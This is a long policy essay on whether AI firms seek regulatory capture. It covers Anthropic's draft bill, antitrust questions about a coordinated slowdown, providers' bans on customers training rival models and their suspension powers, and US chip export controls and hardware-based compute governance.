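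A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was milder than critics of its public proposals might have expected. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web reported that Anthropic found its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and would rewrite it.

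This draft would do little to exclude competitors. A government that must prove imminent catastrophe in court cannot easily stop a newcomer's model, and letting anyone act as an evaluator should make testing cheaper. Large developers could still benefit, because they would have fewer duties if Congress overrode state AI safety laws, which mainly cover them. That is closer to the weak regulation that Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared than to Stigler's barrier to entry.

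### How a safety rule could deter a newcomer

Some safety duties cost large and small companies about the same. Suppose that testing, audits and legal advice cost every developer $5 million a year, and each developer's profit before these costs is 20 per cent of its revenue.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue | Profit before compliance | Profit after compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
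| $20 million | 25% | $4 million | −$1 million |
| $500 million | 1% | $100 million | $95 million |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | $10 billion | $9.995 billion |

The cost now leaves the smallest developer losing money but barely affects the largest. The largest would gain from the rule overall if losing small competitors let it raise its prices by more than 0.01 per cent without losing customers. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objects to Amodei's proposals on these grounds, arguing that only rich companies could afford independent testing.

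State laws avoid most of this problem by exempting small developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California's law uses the same revenue threshold for its main duties, and the Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would sort developers into tiers to spare small ones. Under a $500 million threshold, the smallest developer in the table would pay nothing.

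A threshold can discourage a company from growing past it. In the example, a developer with revenue between $500 million and $525 million would earn less than one that stopped at $500 million. But a company that doubled its revenue every year would pass through that range in less than a month, so the threshold would rarely be a reason to stop growing.

More importantly, revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors could train a powerful model before it sold anything, and a revenue threshold would exempt it. An established company would have a good safety argument for closing this gap, but it would also be asking lawmakers to burden a competitor. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would cover the start-up, but companies have lobbied over those thresholds too. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to raise the one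 in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

Revenue thresholds also don't protect competition between large companies. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators before any law required them, so making them compulsory would impose most of the new costs on its rivals. Similarly, under OpenAI's proposal, American companies could favour their own methods if they wrote the international standards. A standard that set the level of safety and let developers choose how to reach it would reduce this advantage.

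Limits on open-weight models could do more to protect the leading companies. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and run. Small companies can build products on them without paying for a huge training run, and customers have an alternative to paid services. Expensive tests could discourage developers from giving models away, since a free model brings in no sales to cover the cost. Exempting small companies from testing would not help them if the large developers they depended on stopped publishing weights.

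There is also a good safety reason to limit open-weight models. Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours in June because the model ran on computers the company controlled, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. This makes it especially hard to tell whether a company that wants such limits is worried about misuse or about losing customers. The motive matters less if independent tests show that a particular model is dangerous.

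### Agreeing to slow down

Antitrust law normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that the law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had discussed. Amodei thought companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not wait for one (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

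A slowdown among the leading companies would not by itself keep newcomers out. If the leaders took two years over a model that would otherwise take one, they would save money and their customers would wait longer for better models, but outsiders would have an extra year to catch up. Companies that agreed to slow down would therefore have a reason to want a law that held outsiders back too. A legal speed limit on the most advanced models would partly do this, because outsiders could catch up with the leaders but would struggle to overtake them.

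On 18 September four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which could harm paying customers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Stan notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. These show that executives supported a slowdown, but the subscribers need to prove an agreement, because companies that separately reach the same view have not broken the Sherman Act.

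An antitrust exemption could be much narrower than one that allows a coordinated slowdown. Mills describes a bipartisan bill by Senators Banks and Schiff that would protect AI companies when they share information about threats. Gold (2026) reports another attempt to get an exemption through Congress in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. If that exemption also blocked private lawsuits, customers would lose one of the few ways to challenge an agreement to slow down.

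AI companies may not need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use such guidance to explain which safety talks are acceptable, while leaving courts free to punish a cartel. Companies that want an exemption are not necessarily acting in bad faith, however, since those facing a lawsuit over a slowdown have good reason to want legal certainty.

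### Critics on the left and right

People with very different politics have accused the companies of seeking protection. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) support structured safety talks but call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, on the right, said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, invokes the economists' story of bootleggers and Baptists, who both supported bans on selling alcohol, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because they could then sell more of their own. It casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

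Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture because they come from companies that would profit from fewer rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but acknowledges that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers against competitors in recent decades. This record is a reason not to assume that AI firms want rules to block competitors, though the paper was written before the 2026 proposals.

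Amodei answered the charge in an online exchange with the investor Gavin Baker, calling it too simple to equate regulation with capture. He also said that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune. He could be both the bootlegger and the Baptist, since he may sincerely want a rule that would also make his company richer. But outsiders can check his claim about who bears the burden.

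### Tests of the companies' motives

The best evidence would come from cases where safety and profit conflict. One test is whether a company supports rules that restrict it more than its competitors. Support for a speed limit on frontier development is better evidence than support for a fixed testing cost, because the limit restrains the leader first. Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race. If so, the limit would slow it down but also protect it from being overtaken. Support for a limit that applied only to the leading company until others caught up would be more convincing.

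A company's lobbying proposals on exemptions would also show whether it wanted to keep out competitors or was worried about safety. A company trying to keep out competitors would try to lower the revenue threshold for everyone, while one worried about safety could accept exemptions for small developers with weak models and object only when an exemption covered a dangerous model.

Whether a company's position changes with its fortunes is also evidence of its motives. Amodei advocated AI regulation to the Senate in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller and had less of a market to protect. This is some evidence that he wasn't just protecting Anthropic, although it already had more money than most potential competitors. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic fell behind and still supported strict rules.

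Private proposals can also be compared with public ones. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Amodei had called in June for a power to block models, and Anthropic's leaked draft includes that power but makes it hard to use. The company may have wanted a weaker law, or may have thought a stronger one could not pass. Its response to amendments that strengthened the bill would help show which explanation is right.

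The most useful test of the antitrust waiver is which conditions the companies would accept. Congress could limit a waiver to specific safety measures, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, put government officials in the meetings, publish records of what the companies agreed, and make the waiver expire after a year. These conditions would barely hinder a company that only wanted time to make its models safer, but they would make a cartel much harder to run.

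## How do AI firms regulate their own customers and rivals?

AI firms regulate their customers and rivals mainly through contracts that the firms write, interpret and enforce themselves. A company that sells access to a model can see how customers use it and cut them off without a new law or a court order. Companies have used this power against hackers and fraudulent accounts, but also against businesses that compete with them.

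### From terms of service to suspension

A business usually uses a model through an API, a connection that lets its software send requests and receive answers. A customer who accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also accepts a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses, and a policy that sets out which countries the company serves. Anthropic can change the terms with 30 days' notice.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers' rules as of November 2025. All five banned illegal activity and harm to children, but only Anthropic and OpenAI specifically banned developing weapons. Some rules allowed a use on conditions. Anthropic, for example, required customers to involve a human when they used its models for high-risk work such as insurance or hiring. Much of the wording was so vague that researchers had to guess whether it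 allowed their studies.

To enforce these rules, Anthropic can ask customers to prove who they are and what they are using the model for. The *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, let it monitor use and block particular requests without notice. But customers can choose to have SpaceXSI delete each request and answer within an hour and keep no logs, even for safety, so it cannot investigate them later. Providers can also release a powerful model first to customers they have checked.

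The harshest penalty is to cut a customer off. Anthropic can suspend a customer that it "reasonably believes" has broken certain rules. The same clause allows suspension if serving that customer would become materially more expensive. SpaceXSI gives customers at least two business days to fix most problems, except in cases such as illegal activity or an urgent security risk. In its business terms of May 2025, OpenAI promised reasonable efforts to warn customers first and to keep emergency suspensions narrow.

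Appeals usually start with the company that imposed the penalty. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) direct individual users to its support team. If that fails, most disputes go to arbitration, where a private decision-maker rules instead of a court. Anthropic's business customers must first spend up to 45 days trying to settle, and Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. These customers can ask a court for an urgent order restoring access, but a start-up whose only product runs on Claude, Anthropic's model, may not be able to afford the case.

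### The ban on building rivals

Four of the main providers ban customers from using their services to train competing models. OpenAI's wording below comes from its May 2025 business terms, and Google's comes from an April 2025 version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*.

| Provider | What customers may not do | Exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | Uses that Anthropic expressly approves |
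| OpenAI | Use outputs to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | Some models that sort data, and customised versions of OpenAI's own models |
| Google | Use the service to "develop models that compete with the Services" | None |
| SpaceXSI | Use outputs to train "any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems" | Whatever the customer's order form permits |

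SpaceXSI's clause covers even models that don't compete with anyone. So does Anthropic's usage policy, which forbids customers from training any AI model on its outputs without permission, according to KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026). The Anthropic clause in the table also covers any competing product, so a customer can become a competitor without changing anything. For example, a company selling a coding assistant built on Claude became a competitor when Anthropic launched its own, Claude Code, in 2025.

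OpenAI's exceptions suggest that its ban is mainly commercial. A customer may train a model to sort data, but may not distribute the model or sell access to it. Selling a spam filter doesn't make it more dangerous, but it might take business from OpenAI. Companies that build on other firms' models protect themselves in the same way. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, forbids customers in its *Enterprise Terms of Service* from using its outputs to compete with it or to train AI models without permission.

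### Whom Anthropic has cut off

In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of its Claude 3 capacity from Windsurf, a coding tool that competed with Claude Code. Windsurf got less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity, but its free and trial users lost direct access to those models. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason was a report that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

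Kaplan did not claim that Windsurf was dangerous, so the decision was openly commercial. Claude Code stood to gain, as did Google, whose Gemini model Windsurf began offering at a discount. OpenAI never bought Windsurf, whose leaders went to Google while the rest of the business merged with Cognition.

Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of the ban on building competing products. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* cites a WIRED report that OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. OpenAI replied that it used Claude for standard benchmarking and safety work (Crouse 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

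Both descriptions could be accurate. A test that shows which model handles a suicidal user better can help OpenAI make its model both safer and more competitive. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations but did not say whether OpenAI would qualify. OpenAI lost a way to compare its models with a rival's, and some safety tests that would benefit the public may no longer happen. OpenAI said it had not restricted Anthropic's access in return.

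In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other unsupported countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that governments could compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services, wherever their subsidiaries operated. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among those that could lose access. All three develop AI models, so the rule also weakened Anthropic's competitors.

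But Anthropic also gave up paying customers, and an unnamed executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Accepting that loss is better evidence of a security motive than anything in the Windsurf case, though a company might also accept one to slow its rivals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Amodei had already called publicly for technological sanctions on China.

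### Early access to models that can hack

Anthropic had a stronger safety argument when, in April 2026, it gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities. Those organisations gained a head start in repairing their systems, while smaller companies and independent security researchers had to wait, even if they ran software with the same flaws. Anthropic gave up immediate sales to everyone else but gained influence over large organisations that wanted access.

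How much the public benefits depends on who gets access. If the maintainers of a widely used web browser fix a flaw, everyone who updates it is safer, whereas a bank that repairs its own website mainly protects its customers. A provider concerned with safety would therefore include volunteers who maintain common software, even though they have little money to spend on AI. The same test would apply to the trusted partners that the US government helps to choose.

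### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Providers object when a competitor distils their models without permission, because the competitor can copy abilities for much less than they cost to develop.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so many of them may not have looked unusual on their own. In June the company accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

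Anthropic's main safety argument against distillation is that distilled models copy the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, distilled the cyber abilities of leading US models. It also objects that distillation helps foreign laboratories keep pace with US companies, which is a commercial concern as well as a security one. The safety argument would justify action against any developer that released a dangerous model without safeguards, but the ban in Anthropic's terms would also stop a competitor whose safeguards were better than Anthropic's.

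A company's conduct can have little to do with whether the rules exclude it, as ByteDance's case shows. In 2023, ByteDance's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling competitors' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Anthropic had not accused ByteDance of distillation by August 2026, but the ownership rule excludes the company anyway.

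Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses the US government of a double standard. In September the Justice Department argued in court that training AI on copyrighted text is fair use, yet the government calls it a "malicious attack" when Chinese companies train on American models' answers. But those companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts, which would be wrong whatever the law on training. The double-standard objection is stronger against AI firms' contractual ban on such training, which also applies to customers who pay under their own names.

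Anthropic estimates that its newer defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The estimate doesn't cover how many innocent customers those defences flag. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 business customers are distilling, and its detector flags 95 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 95 distillers and 999 innocent customers. If the provider acted on the detector alone, about nine in ten of the customers it punished would be innocent.

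KIberblick describes an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News from 24 November, which said that Anthropic had given the poster's company 24 hours to prove it was not distilling Claude. The poster said the company trained no models and suspected that its automated tests had looked like data collection. The poster has not published Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented publicly two days later, so the accusation may have been justified or may never have been made. Even so, a company that trains no models would find it hard to prove within a day that it was not distilling Claude.

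### Private governors

Legal scholars studied this kind of private rule-making before chatbots became common. In a 2018 article, "The New Governors", Kate Klonick described how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube decided what people could post. The companies developed detailed rules and trained moderators to apply them, somewhat as courts apply law. Klonick attributed this to American ideas about free speech, a sense of corporate responsibility and the need to keep users. But users had no vote on the rules and few ways to hold the companies to account.

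Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale extended this research to model marketplaces, websites where people share AI models, such as Hugging Face and Civitai. A marketplace has trouble judging a model because the harm depends on what people later do with it. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a forum known for racist abuse, but people who already had the file could keep using it. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can keep enforcing its rules, which makes it a more effective and more powerful policer than a marketplace.

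Providers can also act faster than governments and know more about how people misuse their models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported banning accounts used in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A regulator without access to the company's records could hardly have detected the campaign or stopped it as quickly.

That knowledge is a reason to let providers act first in an emergency, but not to give them the final decision. AI providers often compete with their customers, as the dentists on North Carolina's board competed with the teeth-whitening businesses they ordered to stop. Facebook, by contrast, rarely competed with the people whose posts it removed.

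### What app stores show

Apple has long held similar power over the companies that sell apps for its phones. In 2018 it launched a tool that let parents limit their children's screen time, and over the following year it removed or restricted several competing apps. Apple said these apps used technology that gave them too much access to users' phones. The risk was real, but Apple had tolerated it before launching its own tool. After complaints, Apple let such apps use the technology again but limited what they could do with the data, which addressed the risk without removing the competitors.

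Courts have also limited how far Apple can go in punishing a developer. In August 2020 Apple removed Fortnite from its App Store because the game's maker, Epic Games, had added its own payment system. Apple also threatened to cut off Epic's access to the tools it needed to maintain the Unreal Engine, software on which many other game developers depend. A federal judge let Apple keep Fortnite out of the store but barred it from cutting off Epic's access to those tools. In 2021 she ruled that Epic had not proved Apple was an illegal monopolist, but ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways to pay. In 2025 she found that Apple had wilfully violated that order.

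The EU went further in its Digital Markets Act of 2022, which requires the largest app stores to publish fair and non-discriminatory conditions of access, provide a way to settle disputes, and refrain from using business customers' private data to compete with them. The Act predates ChatGPT and does not list AI models among the services it covers, but the same duties would address many complaints about AI providers.

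### What restrains the providers

Customers can leave, as Windsurf did when it turned to Gemini. Suppose a customer earns $500,000 a year with one provider's model, would earn $450,000 with the next best, and would spend $30,000 on switching. It would put up with new rules that cost it less than $80,000 in the first year. As competing models become more alike, that figure falls and providers have to treat customers better. But switching does little to help customers avoid the ban on building rivals, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI all impose one.

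Open-weight models offer more freedom, because nobody can suspend a customer who runs a model on its own computers. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that explicitly lets people train other models on its outputs. However, some of the developers that Anthropic accuses of distillation also publish open-weight models. If distillation helps them keep pace, as Anthropic says, stopping it will make their models less competitive with Claude. That would weaken one of the main restraints on Anthropic, even if its safety reasons for stopping distillation were sound.

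Contracts can restrain providers as well as customers. Anthropic promises business customers that it will not train models on their data, and it must give 30 days' notice before ending a contract without cause. Large customers may be able to negotiate more protections, such as a human review before suspension or time to move to another provider, but small ones usually have to accept the standard terms.

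US competition law gives excluded customers limited help. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that a monopolist generally has no duty to deal with its competitors. In 1985 it had upheld a narrow exception, against a ski company that stopped selling a joint ticket with a smaller neighbour even though the ticket had been profitable. Windsurf's case looks similar, because Anthropic stopped supplying an existing customer that was willing to pay. But Windsurf would also have had to show that Anthropic had monopoly power, and Windsurf's quick switch to Gemini suggests that it did not. An excluded customer would have a stronger case if one provider's models were so far ahead that there was no adequate substitute.

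## What power does control over AI chips give, and to whom?

Whoever controls AI chips can influence who trains and runs advanced AI. The US government has the most control, followed by Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips. A business that Anthropic cuts off can switch to another provider's model, but a developer that cannot buy or rent chips has no alternative. The US government says it controls chip exports to protect national security, but revenue, diplomacy and the interests of American companies have also influenced its export decisions.

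### Why chips are a lever

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it runs on. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, named four properties that make this practical. Chips are detectable, because large training runs need thousands of them in buildings that draw a lot of power. They are excludable, since whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy published data or algorithms. They are quantifiable, because inspectors can count them and measure their speed. Finally, very few companies make them.

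The supply chain starts with ASML, a Dutch firm and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs chips for TSMC to make, and had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre chip designs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A few large cloud companies buy chips in bulk and rent them out. The US government can regulate most of this chain because its export rules cover many foreign products that depend on American technology.

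### From counting chips to switching them off

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to govern AI through hardware by how close they are to working. The table uses those ratings and starts with the tools that give the least control.

| Tool | Who holds the switch | Readiness | How the holder could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of chip sales and use | The agency that receives them | Cloud records exist now; a chip registry is near-term | Spying on companies or critics |
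| Export licences | The exporting government | In use | Raising money, winning concessions, rewarding friends |
| Customer checks | Cloud companies | Cutting customers off is in use; identity checks are near-term | Holding back competitors |
| Location checks | Whoever runs the servers | Software version is near-term | Mapping customers' data centres |
| On-chip limits and off-switches | Whoever signs the chips' licences | Needs research and development | Disabling a rival's or a country's AI |

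Reports on chip use give a government information but do not stop anyone from using the chips. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, and software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work. Reports can also leak, which would show competitors how much computing power they would need to copy a model.

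An export licence can stop a sale, but it does not let officials see where a chip goes afterwards. Checks on cloud customers cover people who rent chips instead of buying them. Sastry and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the rules for these checks, because cloud companies have a profit motive to approve too many customers. Some cloud companies also have a motive to approve too few, because they sell AI models that compete with their customers' models. A customer can also hide a large training run by splitting it between providers. Training the language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which its developers could have split into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each.

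Location checks would follow a chip after its sale. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so after t seconds the chip can be no further away than

(speed of light × t) / 2

Suppose a buyer says that its chips are in Singapore. A chip that answers a server there within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because a poor connection can also delay a reply from a chip that is in Singapore. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters that such checks would reveal only a chip's country, but that this was far more than export officials knew. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

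The semiconductor industry's trade association called tracking AI chips "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could be done. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This puts Nvidia, a private company, in charge of a tool that can also show it where its customers keep their chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes another objection, that foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips may abandon American technology.

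On-chip mechanisms would give the most control, because they could limit what a chip does wherever it is. One design that Ansari describes spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each has an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and only a signed digital licence can top it up. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables the part of the chip it guards. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. A milder scheme would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

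The H100 can already count its own operations, but its owner may be able to tamper with the counters. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. An off-switch could stop a dangerous training run without anyone sending inspectors. It could also shut down a company that refused a political demand, and a hacker who stole the signing keys could use it too. Nvidia has said that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). The company has a commercial reason to say so, but the security risk is real.

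### Quotas, fees and shares

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that divided the world into three tiers. Close allies would have been able to buy advanced chips easily, countries such as China would not have been able to buy them, and most other countries would have received quotas. The quotas had a security purpose, since they would have made it harder for China to obtain chips through a third country, but they would also have let the US government decide how much AI computing power dozens of friendly countries could have. The rule also had a commercial side, because large American cloud companies could have gotten general permission to build abroad if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

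The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, days before companies had to comply. It said the rule burdened American industry and damaged diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, point out that this explanation did not address the dangers the rule was supposed to prevent. They blame the policy's design, arguing that officials had never defined the harm they wanted to stop. Officials could therefore change course without evidence about that harm, and the debate became a negotiation over industrial advantage. The withdrawal may still have been right, since a badly designed quota can do more harm than it prevents.

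In December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue, which President Trump put at 25 per cent. At that rate, refusing licences for $10 billion of sales would cost the government $2.5 billion. This resembles the models in which a regulator's funding rises with the sales of the products it regulates. The fee itself did little for security, because it doesn't change what a military laboratory can do with a chip, though the administration could argue that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 under these licences, so the revenue has ended.

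Trump also owns Nvidia shares worth between $11 million and $55 million, according to a Reuters review cited in China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). In November he pressed the company to take back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive after admitting to extramarital affairs. The shares rose 31.5 per cent on the day Huang returned, which may have made Trump up to $17 million richer. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and that he cannot direct them.

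Democrats in Congress are also asking whether officials interfered in an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) says Nvidia reportedly told investigators that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, had given it permission to contact them. The Commerce Department says he gave no advance permission. The president profits when a company his administration licenses does well, so outsiders have reason to want the grounds for each licence published, although none of this shows that anyone traded a licence for personal gain.

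### Three bills in the defence bill

Congress may soon take some of this discretion away. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet passed this one.

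The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It fits the stated security purpose best of the three, because a president cannot offer China chips in a deal if the law bans their sale. *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) describes a White House keen to steady relations with Beijing, which gives it a diplomatic reason to want flexibility over chips. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier measure and now claimed to support this one. Nvidia has little to lose from the bill, since it has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

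The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing with a requirement that ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China. This is easier on ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, but it gives US officials more power than a ban would, because they can ask for something in return for a permit.

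The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to mandate tracking of exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who claims no legal expertise, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lets the department choose between methods, including location checks and "periodic" audits, and gives it up to a year to impose them. Rehman objects that companies can move incriminating items before auditors arrive unless the audits are random or come at very short notice. The vague wording also lets officials be strict with one exporter and lenient with another.

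### Warnings and safeguards

Supporters of compute governance have warned about its dangers. Sastry and colleagues write that central control over computing could help companies capture the state, and help governments suppress dissent or entrench existing inequalities. Ansari adds that chip-importing countries will resist a remote off-switch because a few chip-producing states would control it. Gupta and Reddie think rules based on computing power also favour the companies with the most of it, which can then influence what regulators measure.

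One safeguard is to keep the controls narrow. Only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip, so Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer devices and small users. A 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and a training run of that size would have cost at least $100 million at the time. But as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models will need less computing power, and officials will have good reasons to lower the threshold until it covers universities and small companies.

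Another safeguard is to divide the off-switch between several key-holders. Suppose seven governments hold keys, and a chip's licence needs k signatures to renew. Any k governments can approve a dangerous training run, and any 8 − k can shut down harmless chips by refusing to sign. A single government can therefore switch off everyone's chips if all seven must sign, or approve anything if one signature is enough. If four must sign, either abuse takes four governments, though that is little protection if four of the seven are close allies. Ansari rates this kind of shared control as speculative because nobody has built a prototype.

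Open designs would let outsiders check that a security block only counts operations and does not copy a customer's data. Inspectors would also have to take some finished chips apart to check that the factory built the published design, since Ansari considers a flaw inserted during design or manufacture the most serious threat from a hostile state.

Expiry dates are harder to apply to chips than to laws. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing controls at least once a year, with a right to challenge them in court. But if Congress let a law on off-switches lapse, the switches would still be in the chips. If the chips stopped working without new licences, abolishing the agency that signed them would shut down every data centre that used those chips, which would be too disruptive however badly the agency behaved. Chips that ran without restrictions once their licences expired would avoid this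 problem, but anyone who could block the renewal messages would then escape control.

### What weakens the lever

Smuggling already weakens control over AI chips. Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, and Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms.

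Chinese production could further weaken the power that comes from controlling AI chips. The assessments Ansari collects disagree about how advanced that production is. One puts China generations behind in areas such as lithography, while another finds its chips close to recent Western designs. One game-theoretic model suggests that very strict controls can speed up a rival's own production, so overusing them may weaken that power.

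Developers also need fewer controlled chips than they used to. Gupta and Reddie note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on chips that complied with US export rules. They also describe small targeting and detection systems that never needed advanced chips, such as the models Ukraine's military runs on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, which makes training harder to detect. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the best ones. Sastry and colleagues expect the most capable models to keep needing the most computing power, so control over chips should remain useful longest against the leading developers.

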